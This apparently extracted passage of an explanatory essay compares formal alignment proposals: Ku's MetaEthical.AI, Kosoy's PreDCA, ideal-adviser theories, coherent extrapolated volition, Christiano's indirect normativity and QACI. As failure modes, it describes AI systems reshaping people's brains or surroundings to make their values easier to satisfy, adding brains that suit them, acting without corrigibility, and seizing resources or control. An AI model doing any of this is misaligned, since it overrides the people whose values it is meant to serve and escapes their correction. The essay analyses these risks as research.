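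Charity can also lead to the wrong answer. If Nora's brain had a fourth cell that switched on when her phone rang and kept the hand cell off, she would leave her umbrella behind whenever the phone rang, even when the clouds were dark and she had no coat. The ringing might make her forget the umbrella, or carrying it during a call might be worth −9 to her, which is worse than risking the rain at −8. The two explanations are about equally short, but only the second makes her rational in every state, so the program would favour it. If she had forgotten the umbrella, an AI that acted on the result would let her get soaked.

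A real brain would provide more evidence. If a scan showed that the ringing disrupts Nora's memory and leaves her dislike of rain unchanged, an algorithm that treats the lapse as a preference would match her brain less closely. This is an advantage over inferring values from behaviour, and Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences shares it. But designers still have to decide how much extra irrationality to accept for a closer match.

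*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that methods such as inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Ku's program makes the same assumption and also uses it to choose between interpretations. If a person's values had no common measure, the program would still assign that person the best-fitting utility functions it could find.

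A complete search over possible algorithms may also select a strange algorithm that scores slightly better than the right one, because the criteria are only a proxy for a correct interpretation. And if the AI can change a brain before the program reads it, it has a reason to make the brain simpler, since someone with a single obsession is consistent, easy to compress and easy to satisfy.

### What the symbols refer to

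Ku does not assume at the start that the cloud cell refers to the weather, so we cannot yet call it a belief about rain. The simplest mental states refer only to their own occurrence, so the cell's activity means just that the cell is active. The program then builds more complex meanings from logic and causation, such as "whatever causes this grey patch and those cold drops".

According to Ku, a brain's thoughts refer to external things only if its workings are better explained by assuming it thinks about the causes of its sensations than by assuming it thinks about the sensations alone. Nora's brain does no reasoning about causes, so her wish to stay dry would concern only a sensation, and an AI could satisfy it by numbing her skin.

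For brains that do reason about causes, Ku distinguishes what a term means from what it refers to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Ku represents a meaning as an "intension", roughly a function that takes a possible world and returns what the term refers to in that world. The program finds the intension in the brain and applies it to the AI's model of the actual world.

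This is a direct answer to the pointers problem, and it works best for things that exist. It works less well for the woman who wants her grandfather's ghost to be at peace. If her brain represents the ghost as whatever makes the stair creak, the term refers to a loose board, but if the description also requires the cause to be her grandfather, it refers to nothing. One reader of Ku's code raised a related worry that the thing in the world that best matches a person's concept may not be what the person wants to refer to.

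A powerful AI could also make new things fit an old description. If a man's concept of his friends amounts to "whatever causes these voices and these messages", the AI could fit it by producing the voices and messages itself. Designers could restrict the concept to whatever caused them before the AI existed, but it would then exclude any friends the man made after that.

### Whether a brain alone fixes what it wants

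One critic argued that the program looks for desires in the wrong place, because a person's desires depend on their surroundings, as a thermostat's purpose does. In a simple thermostat, a metal spring bends with the temperature and closes a switch. Nobody can tell what the thermostat is for without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, an AI that first met a person with an electrode in their pleasure centre might conclude that people value pleasant brain states. If it first met people with much the same brains in the environment where they evolved, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies.

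Ku replied that a system as simple as a thermostat refers only to its own sensory states. People can refer to external things because their brains contain descriptions of them. If desires depended directly on distant objects, it would be hard to explain how those objects influence what a person does.

This is a good reply for most adult desires. Someone who moves from a house with a heater to one with an air conditioner still wants to be comfortable, and soon learns what the new switch does. The program also takes into account how each brain would respond to all possible inputs, not just those it has received. The person with the electrode would therefore count as someone who would respond differently to food, company and a life without the electrode. The objection is stronger for hunger and other basic urges, which may involve no description of anything outside the body.

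The critic then asked for whom Ku's interpretation is supposed to be a better explanation. A being that knew the position of every particle could predict a person's behaviour from physics, without attributing any desires or beliefs. Ku still regards desires and beliefs as real, because a physical state counts as a desire if it plays the right role in the brain. Ku's criteria specify that role, so the interpretation depends on the criteria the designers chose, not on which explanations an AI finds useful. The critic would prefer the AI to interpret people by those people's own standards of what counts as a desire.

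### Living up to one's own standards

The third stage uses people's higher-order preferences to correct their other preferences. For Ku, higher-order preferences include standards for how to decide as well as what to value. A person's "rational utility function" is the one they would arrive at if they made better decisions by these standards, without unrelated distortions of their values.

Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The current version simulates every possible continuation of a person's life and combines the utility functions they would end up with. Three things determine how much each continuation counts:

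- how well the changes in the person's values satisfy their higher-order preferences;
- "agential identity", which is high if nothing else has changed their values;
- how likely the continuation is.

Suppose Tomas cares far more about his neighbours than about strangers, but also thinks he should treat similar cases alike. With invented scores, and a weight equal to the product of all three, three continuations might compare as follows:

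| Continuation | Meets his standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He reads strangers' letters and comes to care about them equally | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 62% |
| He adopts his friends' contempt for strangers to win their approval | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 9% |
| He never thinks about it | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 29% |

The letters have the greatest influence here. But if the program treats their emotional effect as a distortion and lowers the identity score from 0.8 to 0.2, their share falls to 29%. The continuation in which Tomas never thinks about strangers then has the largest share, at 54%.

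In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. The reader added that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Ku expects these changes to include noise, biases and mere associations, but the definition does not list them. Ku also doubts that any standards apply to all agents, and points out that a standard can take a person's present character into account, so living up to it need not make everyone alike.

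The person's own standards therefore determine what counts as a distortion, which is a clearer answer than most proposals give. The answer is less clear if the person has no standard that covers the case. Tomas may have no view on whether moving letters are a good reason to change his mind. The letters' effect would then be a distortion under Ku's definition, and the program would tend to preserve whatever he valued before he read them.

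The likelihood score may have a similar effect. It limits the influence of bizarre lives, but exceptionally reflective lives are also unlikely. If Tomas had a 0.1% chance of spending years thinking carefully about strangers, that continuation would get a weight of only 0.001, even with perfect scores on the other two measures.

An AI could exploit the likelihoods if the program calculated them after the AI began to act. It could surround Tomas with people who admire indifference, which would make the least demanding continuation the most likely. Modeling Tomas before the AI acts, as in Hibbard's repair, would remove this incentive. Extreme continuations could still cause trouble, since if Tomas values consistency above all, he might best satisfy that standard by caring about only one thing.

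### Status and the stability of moral standards

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, doubts that people's deepest standards settle their moral views. Dai thinks that values are largely a status game, and that people rarely discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. A commenter on *Reminder Morality Is Unsolved* suggests that people in such a game might compete over some accidental feature of human motivation and so magnify it, sometimes to an absurd degree, while feeling that they are making moral progress.

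Dai asked Ku how the program would handle the possibility that many people are playing status games that make them want to lock in their moral views rather than reflect further. Ku agreed that people's actual views often depart from correct reasoning based on their fundamental standards. The program is meant to follow only the correct reasoning, so first-order opinions carry little weight unless the person's standards endorse them. Ku thinks status games are a bigger problem for Christiano's 2012 definition, which simulates the whole person, biases included. Ku would not entrust the future to any human's moral judgement, since even history's most virtuous people turned out to have glaring moral flaws.

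This deals with someone whose wish for approval interferes with their reasoning, but not with someone whose standards were themselves shaped by that wish. If a woman's deepest standard is never to question her community's creed, the continuations that satisfy it best are those in which she never does. The program would then report her unchanged views as her rational values, which would be correct by Ku's definition. Ku suspects that most people's standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but leaves this hypothesis about human psychology out of the program.

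### Combining people's values

Two people may use the same word for different things, so the program first restates each utility function in terms of the events in the world it refers to. It then applies a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences into one ranking. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity among the individual rankings.

A reader pointed out that the rule in this stage ranked outcomes but did not measure how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and proposed that people's preferences should rank lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes.

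The ranking also depends on how the AI divides the world into outcomes. Suppose five people must choose between a park and a library, and a simple rule selects the option with the best average rank. Three prefer the park and two the library, so the park wins with an average rank of 1.4 against the library's 1.6. Now suppose the AI lists a library with a red door and one with a blue door as separate outcomes, and everyone slightly prefers red. The three park supporters rank the park first and the red library second, while the other two rank the red library first and the park last. The red library now wins because its average is still 1.6, while the park's has worsened to 1.8.

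Ku's first version assumes that the correct division is given, perhaps by the AI's own model of the world. An AI that could choose its model could therefore influence the result through distinctions that hardly matter to anyone. It could also gain by adding brains with convenient preferences, unless the designers fixed the list of people in advance. Choosing any list or rule is a moral choice. For example, a fixed list of adults would represent children, animals and future people only through those adults' concern for them.

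### Why start from human brains

An engineer who specialises in proving software correct has asked why a definition of good outcomes should refer to human beings. Living things are made of smaller parts and belong to larger groups, and goals defined at one level may look terrible from another. Evolution optimises people, and people optimise computer programs, yet hardly anyone wants an AI to serve evolution or the programs. The engineer adds that designers 150 years ago might have thought it obvious that only members of their own race counted.

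Ku's criteria answer part of this. The requirement to explain as much as possible favours an algorithm for the whole brain over one that describes only the hypothalamus. But the criteria do not select the brains, which Ku supplies as an input. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, by contrast, tries to locate the user in a physical model of the world. A committee or an ant colony might also match some decision algorithm fairly well. Starting from human brains is a moral decision, and it is easy to defend if the aim is to define human values, but it does not show that only human values matter.

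The engineer's other objection, a practical one, is that every part of a specification may interact with every other part, so the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of parts. Evolution did not make human brains easy for a program to interpret, so building a specification around them is unusually risky.

### Unfinished and untested parts

Ku describes the program as an initial prototype. Its first stage measures compression using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This quantity is uncomputable, so Ku would replace it with a finite approximation. The rest of the program should be computable in principle, though it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time.

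In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku reported that about 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test. These were generally the easier procedures, and the tests used simple cases because current machines cannot run code written for an infinitely powerful computer. Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. These tests can show that a procedure does what Ku intended, but not that the intended procedure finds a person's values.

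A reader doubted that anyone knew how to carry out steps such as mapping each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku invited critics to name a specific function that nobody could compute. One strength of writing the definition as code is that a critic can dispute one procedure and suggest a replacement. Ku hopes that others will treat the program as a scaffold and substitute any better philosophical theories they have.

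In the discussion of *Formal alignment*, one participant proposes testing definitions of this kind by asking whether maximising them with unlimited capability would produce good outcomes, regardless of what does the maximising. Another objects that MetaEthical.AI also describes the agent's machinery, so the answer depends on the agent. But the program's main function takes only a world and a set of brains, so the goal it returns can be judged separately from the agent. By that test, the unresolved choices about charity, distortion and outcomes matter more than the computing time.

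Dai more broadly objects to building powerful systems that depend on a single metaethical theory, whether Ku's or another. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), which is not about Ku's theory in particular, he recalls being an intern in a cryptography department and quickly breaking a random number generator that a confident colleague had designed. Cryptographers learn from such experiences not to rely on their own inventions without extensive review. Philosophers rarely get such clear refutations, because someone who accepts a theory's strange consequences can go on believing it. If there are objective moral truths, for example, an AI that serves human values may be aiming at the wrong thing, and if there are none, an AI that searches for them could be disastrous. Dai does not discourage new theories, but he would prefer designs that turn out acceptably under every plausible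 one.

Ku shares the concern that a theory built into an AI may be brittle, and suggests having the AI check the theory against what people mean by "ought". Ideally, the AI could then revise the theory. But the AI would use the program's own method for assigning meanings to find out what people mean, so an error in that method could affect both sides of the comparison. Ku would also make the AI show its reasoning and solve unrelated philosophical problems, so that people could judge its methods. That would help only if people could recognise a good solution, and philosophers still disagree about most proposed solutions.

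## PreDCA: locating the user in a physical model of the world

Ku's program takes a list of brains as its input, whereas the AI in a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has to find its user on its own. It builds a model of the universe, works out which agent in the model created it, infers what that agent wants, and acts on the result. Kosoy first called this PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance"). In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she revised the proposal and called it "physicalist superimitation", a name that reflects how the AI pursues the user's goals better than the user does.

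The AI treats the user's actions as events in its model of the world and learns from them as it would from any other event, so the user does not have to tell it anything. As Martín Soto explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (2022), this leaves the AI with no reward button or stream of ratings to tamper with.

### Which programs the universe runs

An AI can look for its creator only if it has a model of the universe that includes itself. AIXI and similar models of ideal agents describe the world purely as a source of the agent's observations, which leads to odd beliefs. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the idea that a constant of nature will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. It does so because the idea is simple to describe in terms of pixels, even though it is extremely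 complicated to describe in terms of the laws of physics.

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to avoid such problems. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning for cases where the true environment may not be among the hypotheses an agent considers. An AI that is part of the universe is always in this position, since it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore works with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action with the best worst case across that set.

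The "physicalism" is that each hypothesis describes both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs, including results the AI has not yet calculated. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes a hypothesis and returns the computations that the universe runs. The universe counts as running a program if the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. For example, if a robot turns left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the universe is running that program. Similarly, the universe computes 7 × 9 if someone works it out in their head, types it into a calculator or lays out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

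When the connection is less reliable, the transform gives a minimum probability that the universe runs the program. If the robot turns left 90% of the time when the output is 0 and 30% of the time when it is 1, that minimum is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The true probability may be higher, because a closer look at the robot might reveal something else that depends on the output.

In this framework a person is also a program, which takes in what they see and hear and returns what they do, so the AI can find people by the same test. But Soto objects in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that the test picks out programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, and the universe may not be running those programs. For example, a computer that checks whether a number is prime also settles the output of a program that looks for the number's factors, even if nobody runs the second program.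 Soto doubts that Kosoy could remove this quirk without changing the framework substantially.

### Finding the user

The AI next looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. The programmer who started the AI is one, but Soto points out that her cat may be another, because it could have gnawed through the power cable. Distant aliens may also be precursors, because they could have invaded Earth long ago.

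To narrow the list, Kosoy suggests looking for the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. For example, the AI might start up in a room with its user, who can read every character it prints, while it watches the user through a camera. The AI can measure its connection to an agent by calculating how much the agent's observations would reveal about a random change in the AI's output, and how much the AI's observations would reveal about a random change in the agent's behaviour. It can also exclude agents that are much more or less capable than a human, or that do not fit a rough model of the human mind.

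Evolution might pass the first test, if it counts as an agent, since a different course of evolution would have produced no programmers. It would fail the second, because nothing the AI prints on a screen affects evolution within seconds. Another AI would be harder to exclude. If a company uses an automated monitor to read everything the new AI prints, the monitor may be more closely connected to the new AI than the person at the keyboard is. Kosoy wants a classifier to rule out such candidates, but has no concrete plan for building one and thinks it would require knowledge from outside computer science. She also warns designers to make sure that no other agents are in the room.

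The definition of a precursor might also miss the programmer. If a hypothesis implies that she was certain to build the AI, then supposing that she did otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no clear answer. Kosoy suggests applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's choice open.

The AI could also identify a creator who does not exist. It favours simple hypotheses, and the simplest explanation of its observations may be that it is inside a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation would then count as a precursor, and the AI might serve them instead of its real user. Kosoy first proposed discarding any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. She has since conjectured that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs will reach similar conclusions if they share a universe and most of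 their evidence. If so, the AI would believe in a simulation only if its user had reason to believe in it too. The conjecture is unproved, and applying it here requires the user to reason roughly as the theory describes. Soto worries that the AI would still have to search a vast number of hypotheses, and that a simulated "user" could be as similar to a human as the search allowed.

Once the AI has found the user, it considers them only as they were before it could influence them. Like Hibbard's repair, this removes the incentive to make people easier to please. The AI still has plenty of evidence, because the user's program specifies what they would do in any situation, including those they never encountered. However, the AI pursues the values of one person, or one group, at one moment. Soto thinks the user would probably want to leave many decisions to future generations, but that the user's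 biases could still permanently affect the future.

### Scoring utility functions

To infer what the user wants, the AI compares every possible utility function *U* by a rule that rewards simplicity and competence:

score(*U*) = 2^(−*K*(*U*)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the user, according to *U*)

Here *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. The probability that *U* is the user's utility function is proportional to its score. Each extra bit halves the score, so a longer function can score as well as a shorter one only if the user's behaviour is correspondingly harder to match by chance under it.

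Soto's example is a woman called Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. With invented numbers, four explanations might compare as follows:

| What Alice wants | Length | Random policies that do at least as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | 5 bits | 1 in 100 | 100 / 32 ≈ 3.1 |
| Ripe red things | 9 bits | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 / 512 ≈ **19.5** |
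| These four things in this order | 20 bits | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.1 |
| Anything but ripe red things | 10 bits | Almost all | 1 / 1,024 ≈ 0.001 |

"Ripe red things" scores highest. It is four bits longer than "red things", which divides its score by 16, but it makes Alice's choices 100 times harder to match, which multiplies its score by 100. If these were the only candidates, its probability would be about 86%.

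The last two rows show how the rule deals with Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem about inferring values from behaviour alone. Kosoy fixes the planner in advance by assuming the user is better than chance at getting what they want, so an anti-rational Alice, who wants the opposite of what she takes, gets a very low score. That assumption is normative, much like the charity in Ku's algorithm.

A function that rewards Alice for doing exactly what she does is harder to exclude. Suppose she makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and a 200-bit program can reproduce all of them. If every sequence of choices were equally likely, a random policy would match hers with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the function would score 2⁸⁰⁰. Kosoy therefore gives policies with shorter programs a higher probability of being drawn. A random policy then matches Alice's with probability roughly 2⁻²⁰⁰, which reduces the function's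 score to about 1.

### When the simpler function wins

The preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong function. One reader compared two utility functions. The first counts chemical states associated with happiness, and the second counts what people would regard as happiness if they were much wiser. Brains in vats would not satisfy the second, but it is probably longer. Ordinary behaviour might serve both about equally well.

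Suppose the chemical function takes 50 bits to specify and the wiser one takes 60, and only one random policy in 2⁷⁰ does as well as the user on either. The scores are then 2²⁰ and 2¹⁰, so the chemical function scores about 1,000 times higher. The AI would maximise it by putting everyone in a vat, the same perverse optimum that results from maximising reward directly.

The user's program contains evidence against the chemical function, because it includes what they would do if someone offered them an electrode. Refusing would make them look less competent at maximising chemical happiness. But the rule measures how well a whole policy is likely to do, and until an AI can offer electrodes to everyone, such offers are too rare for refusals to affect the score much.

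A related problem is that even a perfectly rational user's behaviour may not determine their utility function. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would do so almost uniquely. A reader pointed out that changing the value of outcomes the agent never brings about would leave its best policy the same. In Go, for instance, making one strange losing position slightly worse should not affect how a winning player plays. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, though a weaker version may be true. The problem matters because a powerful AI could bring about many outcomes that its user never could.

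An AI could not improve on an ideal agent with the same abilities. If the user is less than ideal, the AI can do better, but it cannot infer their goals as accurately. Kosoy hopes that faster computing will give the AI a large enough advantage. Alternatively, she considers giving the AI more ways to act while it maximises a utility function defined over the user's observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the result would be an experience machine like Nozick's.

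### Irrational people and divided minds

Since the rule only compares people with random policies, it can assign a utility function to someone who often makes mistakes. It has more trouble with mistakes that follow a pattern, like those of the woman who wants salad but usually gives in to cake. Suppose "wants cake" and "wants salad" are both 9 bits long, and that one random policy in 10,000 is as good as hers at getting cake, but one in 50 is as good at getting salad. Cake then scores 19.5 and salad about 0.1, so the AI wrongly concludes that her goal is cake.

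Kosoy replies that people change their behaviour when they learn it is irrational, which suggests that the irrationality was not part of what they wanted. She also wants to extend the theory to treat some of a person's thoughts as actions. The woman's resolutions to eat better would then count as evidence, along with what she eats for lunch. This may help with mistakes people would correct, but the AI would still need to know how much weight to give a resolution she never keeps.

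Kosoy answers the objection that people have no utility functions by pointing out that we already assume people have reasonably well-defined values when we ask whether an AI is good or safe. She compares this to speaking of the sun's centre of mass, which is useful even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison is fair for most purposes, but astronomers rarely need to know about the particles at the edge, whereas an AI that maximises a utility function may seek out the cases where the approximation fails. For the same reason, Kosoy's suggestion that designers could probably settle any remaining ambiguity arbitrarily is safe only if the candidate functions agree about what a powerful AI might do.

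It is also unclear which part of a person the AI would identify as the user. Many programs could produce the actions it observes, and it picks the most agent-like one, meaning the one that pursues a simple goal most competently. In an addict, the system that obtains the drug may fit that description better than the whole person, who also wants to quit. The researcher who proposed QACI, an alternative based on predicting a user's answers to questions, doubted that anyone could foresee whether Kosoy's mathematics would select the part of the mind we want. Kosoy suspects that several agents within one person may cooperate and so behave like a single agent, and would extend the theory if they do not.

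### The monotonicity problem

Until recently, the theory could not represent some of the most basic human preferences, even if the AI had found the right person. The original bridge transform shows only that the universe runs at least certain computations, so the AI can never rule out others. Because the AI plans for the worst case, it values each outcome as though the worst possible additional computations were running.

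Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose a person values the green room at 5 and the red room at −3:

| Experiences the universe runs | Value to the person | Value in the original theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3 |
| Red only | −3 | −3 |
| Green only | 5 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If both experiences are running, the person would gain 3 from ending the red one, but the AI would see no benefit. If neither is running, the AI would see no harm in starting the red one. In general, running more computations can never make things worse, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. It implies that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that no world contains enough suffering to be worse than no world at all.

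People can easily imagine fates worse than death. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe them, Kosoy said she did not know. She considered several possibilities, including that people do not think like perfect physicalists, that the theory is wrong, and that we should accept the principle despite its strange consequences. Accepting it would be hard to justify in a definition of human values, since that would replace what people want with what the mathematics can express.

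Ogren proposes a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. An AI that used it could treat an experience as bad in itself, so the values in the example could match the person's own. Kosoy now says the problem seems solved. She had earlier doubted a similar fix, because describing the same world in more detail can reveal more computations, and she expected the fix to interfere with learning.

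The theory limits what a person can value. It has no well-defined count of how many times the universe runs the same computation, so it cannot represent a belief that a thousand identical people in pain are worse than one. Ogren also explains that, under the theory, it does not matter whether a computation runs in a brain or a supercomputer, except through its effects on other computations. This gives the AI a reason not to simulate suffering people in detail, but someone who wants their friends to be made of flesh and blood could not have that wish fulfilled as they understand it. Kosoy may be right that such wishes rest on a philosophical mistake, but her theory would settle the question before the AI had examined anyone's values.

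### An unfinished programme

Physicalist superimitation remains an informal plan. Like Ku's program, it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, so Kosoy treats the definition as a target for a future learning algorithm to approximate. She has renamed the plan "computational superimitation" and the underlying theory "formal computational realism". In 2023 she wrote that progress had been good for the hours worked, but that most of the work remained. Kosoy has since published a series of lectures and a master's thesis that extends infra-Bayesian methods to simple problems of repeated choice. This work strengthens the foundations but does not show that the AI would find the right user or infer the right values.

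Kosoy also acknowledges that the AI would not be corrigible. Once it was confident it had found its user, it would defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function required, like an assistant that has fully updated. She regards corrigibility as too poorly defined to build a plan on, and hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the risk. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, thinks some version of the plan could eventually work, but sees it mainly as evidence that studying the foundations of agency can produce new approaches, and expects better ones to follow.

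## What a person would conclude after ideal deliberation

Kosoy's AI infers a goal from how its user would behave. In another kind of definition, the designers describe better conditions for thinking than anyone has in real life, and the AI pursues whatever the user would conclude under those conditions. Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity, and EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts it with specifying an AI's values directly.

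These definitions assume that a person's idealised judgement is the right authority on what they value. If that is true, designers don't need a list of human biases, because the person will find and correct their own mistakes. But designers still have to specify the conditions for deliberation, and different conditions may lead to different conclusions.

### Full-information theories of the good

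Philosophers developed this idea to explain what is good for a person. A person's good cannot simply be whatever they want, because they may want to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who wants to open a bakery might lose the desire after picturing himself getting up at three every morning.

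A person's good can differ from what a fully informed version of them would want for themselves. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but the informed version would already know. Peter Railton (1986) therefore defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati (1995) called such accounts Ideal Advisor theories and questioned whether one point of view could take in everything the adviser has to compare.

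A 2013 essay co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, examines four objections by the philosopher David Sobel. They come from his 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, which *Against Utilitarianism* also discusses:

- A person's outlook changes over time, so they have many ideal advisers, who may disagree.
- Some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one may make it impossible to judge another fairly. The adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life as someone else is different from living it.
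- This process might drive the adviser insane. An adviser who could stay sane might be too unlike the original person to speak for them.
- The adviser might think that the original person would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life after severe brain damage.

The essay suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade votes. No version would have to live more than one life, and the vote would settle disagreements. The fourth objection remains, and the parliament adds new difficulties, because no member could compare their own life with all the others, and if most of the possible lives led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad.

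The essay also argues that a method for an AI can have flaws that would disqualify a philosophical theory. A theory of the good has to be right in every case, but the method only has to lead to what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". This is reasonable if the AI treats the parliament's verdict as evidence, but less reasonable if the verdict is the AI's goal, because the AI may then look for cases where the parliament is wrong.

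### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a description of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. An AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would extrapolate them once, and the result could be a new goal system that people would be willing to give to a very powerful AI.

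The bleach case shows how the simplest part might work. The AI builds a model of the person's decisions, which correctly predicts that they will drink. If the AI can separate the person's values from their beliefs, it can replace the belief that the glass contains water with the knowledge that it contains bleach and run the model again. The model now predicts that the person would refuse the glass, so the AI brings them water.

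Yudkowsky uses chess to explain why this is not yet a formula. A programmer can't use the instruction to play "good moves", even if told that good moves are wise and well informed. A usable definition would test whether a final position is a win and work backwards from there through every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers would know what to approximate.

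CEV has no equivalent of the test for a win. The condition "knew more" comes closest, because the AI can supply the knowledge. The condition "more the people we wished we were" requires a way to find such wishes in a brain, choose between those that conflict, and change the model to fit them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting a coherent set of wishes out of it takes more than adding facts or running it for longer.

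Even learning more facts may change what a person wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. If enough knowledge turned the first person into someone like the second, an AI that acted on the resulting values would serve an interest the hunter-gatherer never had.

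### Christiano's formal version

Eight years later, Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wrote a definition precise enough to be a mathematical object. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, he explained that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule". That someone is a simulated person:

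1. The designers collect detailed images of one person's brain. The definition searches through all possible mathematical models for one that explains the data.
2. It connects this model to an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. The person can type in any program and see the result.
3. The person thinks for as long as they like. They will probably begin by creating a pleasant place to live and a community to help them, perhaps including copies of themselves.
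4. They eventually output a number. The AI's goal is to make this number as high as possible.

The AI can reason about what answer the simulation would give without anyone having to run it, just as a person can tell that 3 multiplied by itself a million times is odd without calculating the number.

In the last step, the AI's choice can determine the number, even though the number seems to be a mathematical fact, which an AI cannot change. This is possible because the person has enough computing power to simulate universes like ours, including the AI. Suppose the person would output 0.9 if they saw the simulated AI helping people to live well, and 0.1 if they saw it harming people. The real AI runs the same program as the simulated one, so both make the same choice. By deciding to help people, the real AI makes it true that the person outputs 0.9.

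The person can use this to guide the AI in detail, for example by giving a high number only if the AI replaces itself with a better-designed one. They can also settle philosophical questions that the designers left open. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Dai told Ku that he liked this about Christiano's design because the design relies less on a particular theory of what values are.

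Christiano claimed that his was the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think that he had solved the problem of controlling AI, and he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values.

The AI might not understand its goal, which is one reason for caution. Christiano argued that people can be confident the simulated person would not reward torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people would avoid it too. In reply, Dai imagined that the designers replace the brain images with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the images but that no real computer could turn back into them. An unlimited search could still recover the images, so the definition has the same meaning. People who know where the code came from still know that torture would score badly, but the AI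 can't learn this from the code.

Christiano answered that the AI could watch people or ask them. Dai wondered what it could ask, since the designers don't know how to define torture formally. Until the AI understood what the person would reward, it would also have a reason to gather resources without knowing whom this might hurt. One participant feared it might destroy the world in the process, or use up the universe trying to calculate the number. Dai thought an AI clever enough to take over would probably realise it should do so harmlessly, and worried more that it would never get started.

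Christiano's later formulation tries to avoid both the abstract mathematics and the strangeness of a life spent at an unlimited computer. A person today can delegate the judgement to someone they might become in the near future, who can delegate it in turn. These future people live ordinary lives in realistic futures under the AI's protection, and the AI has to predict what they would say they want to happen next. This should be easier for a capable AI than reasoning about a brain with infinite computing power.

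Dai pointed out that a long chain could still end in a future so unusual that the AI could not predict it well. Christiano added that the people at the end of the chain might realise something had gone wrong in their past but keep quiet, because an honest answer would lead the AI to bring about a different future, in which they would not exist. He did not know how to prevent this.

### QACI

Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, avoid modelling a brain separately from its surroundings. Their proposal, QACI, is short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It uses a real event that happens before anyone starts the AI:

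1. A computer generates a very large random file, and a person reads it immediately. The person has resolved that if the file ever contains a question, they will think about it for a week or so and save an answer in an agreed format. In reality, the file contains only noise.
2. The definition searches all possible universes, giving more weight to simpler ones, for places where this exact file occurs. It looks for one program that separates the file from everything else in the world, and another that puts the world back together with a different file of the same length.
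3. It replaces the noise with a question, such as a request for a good way to score actions, and follows the laws of physics forward until an answer appears.
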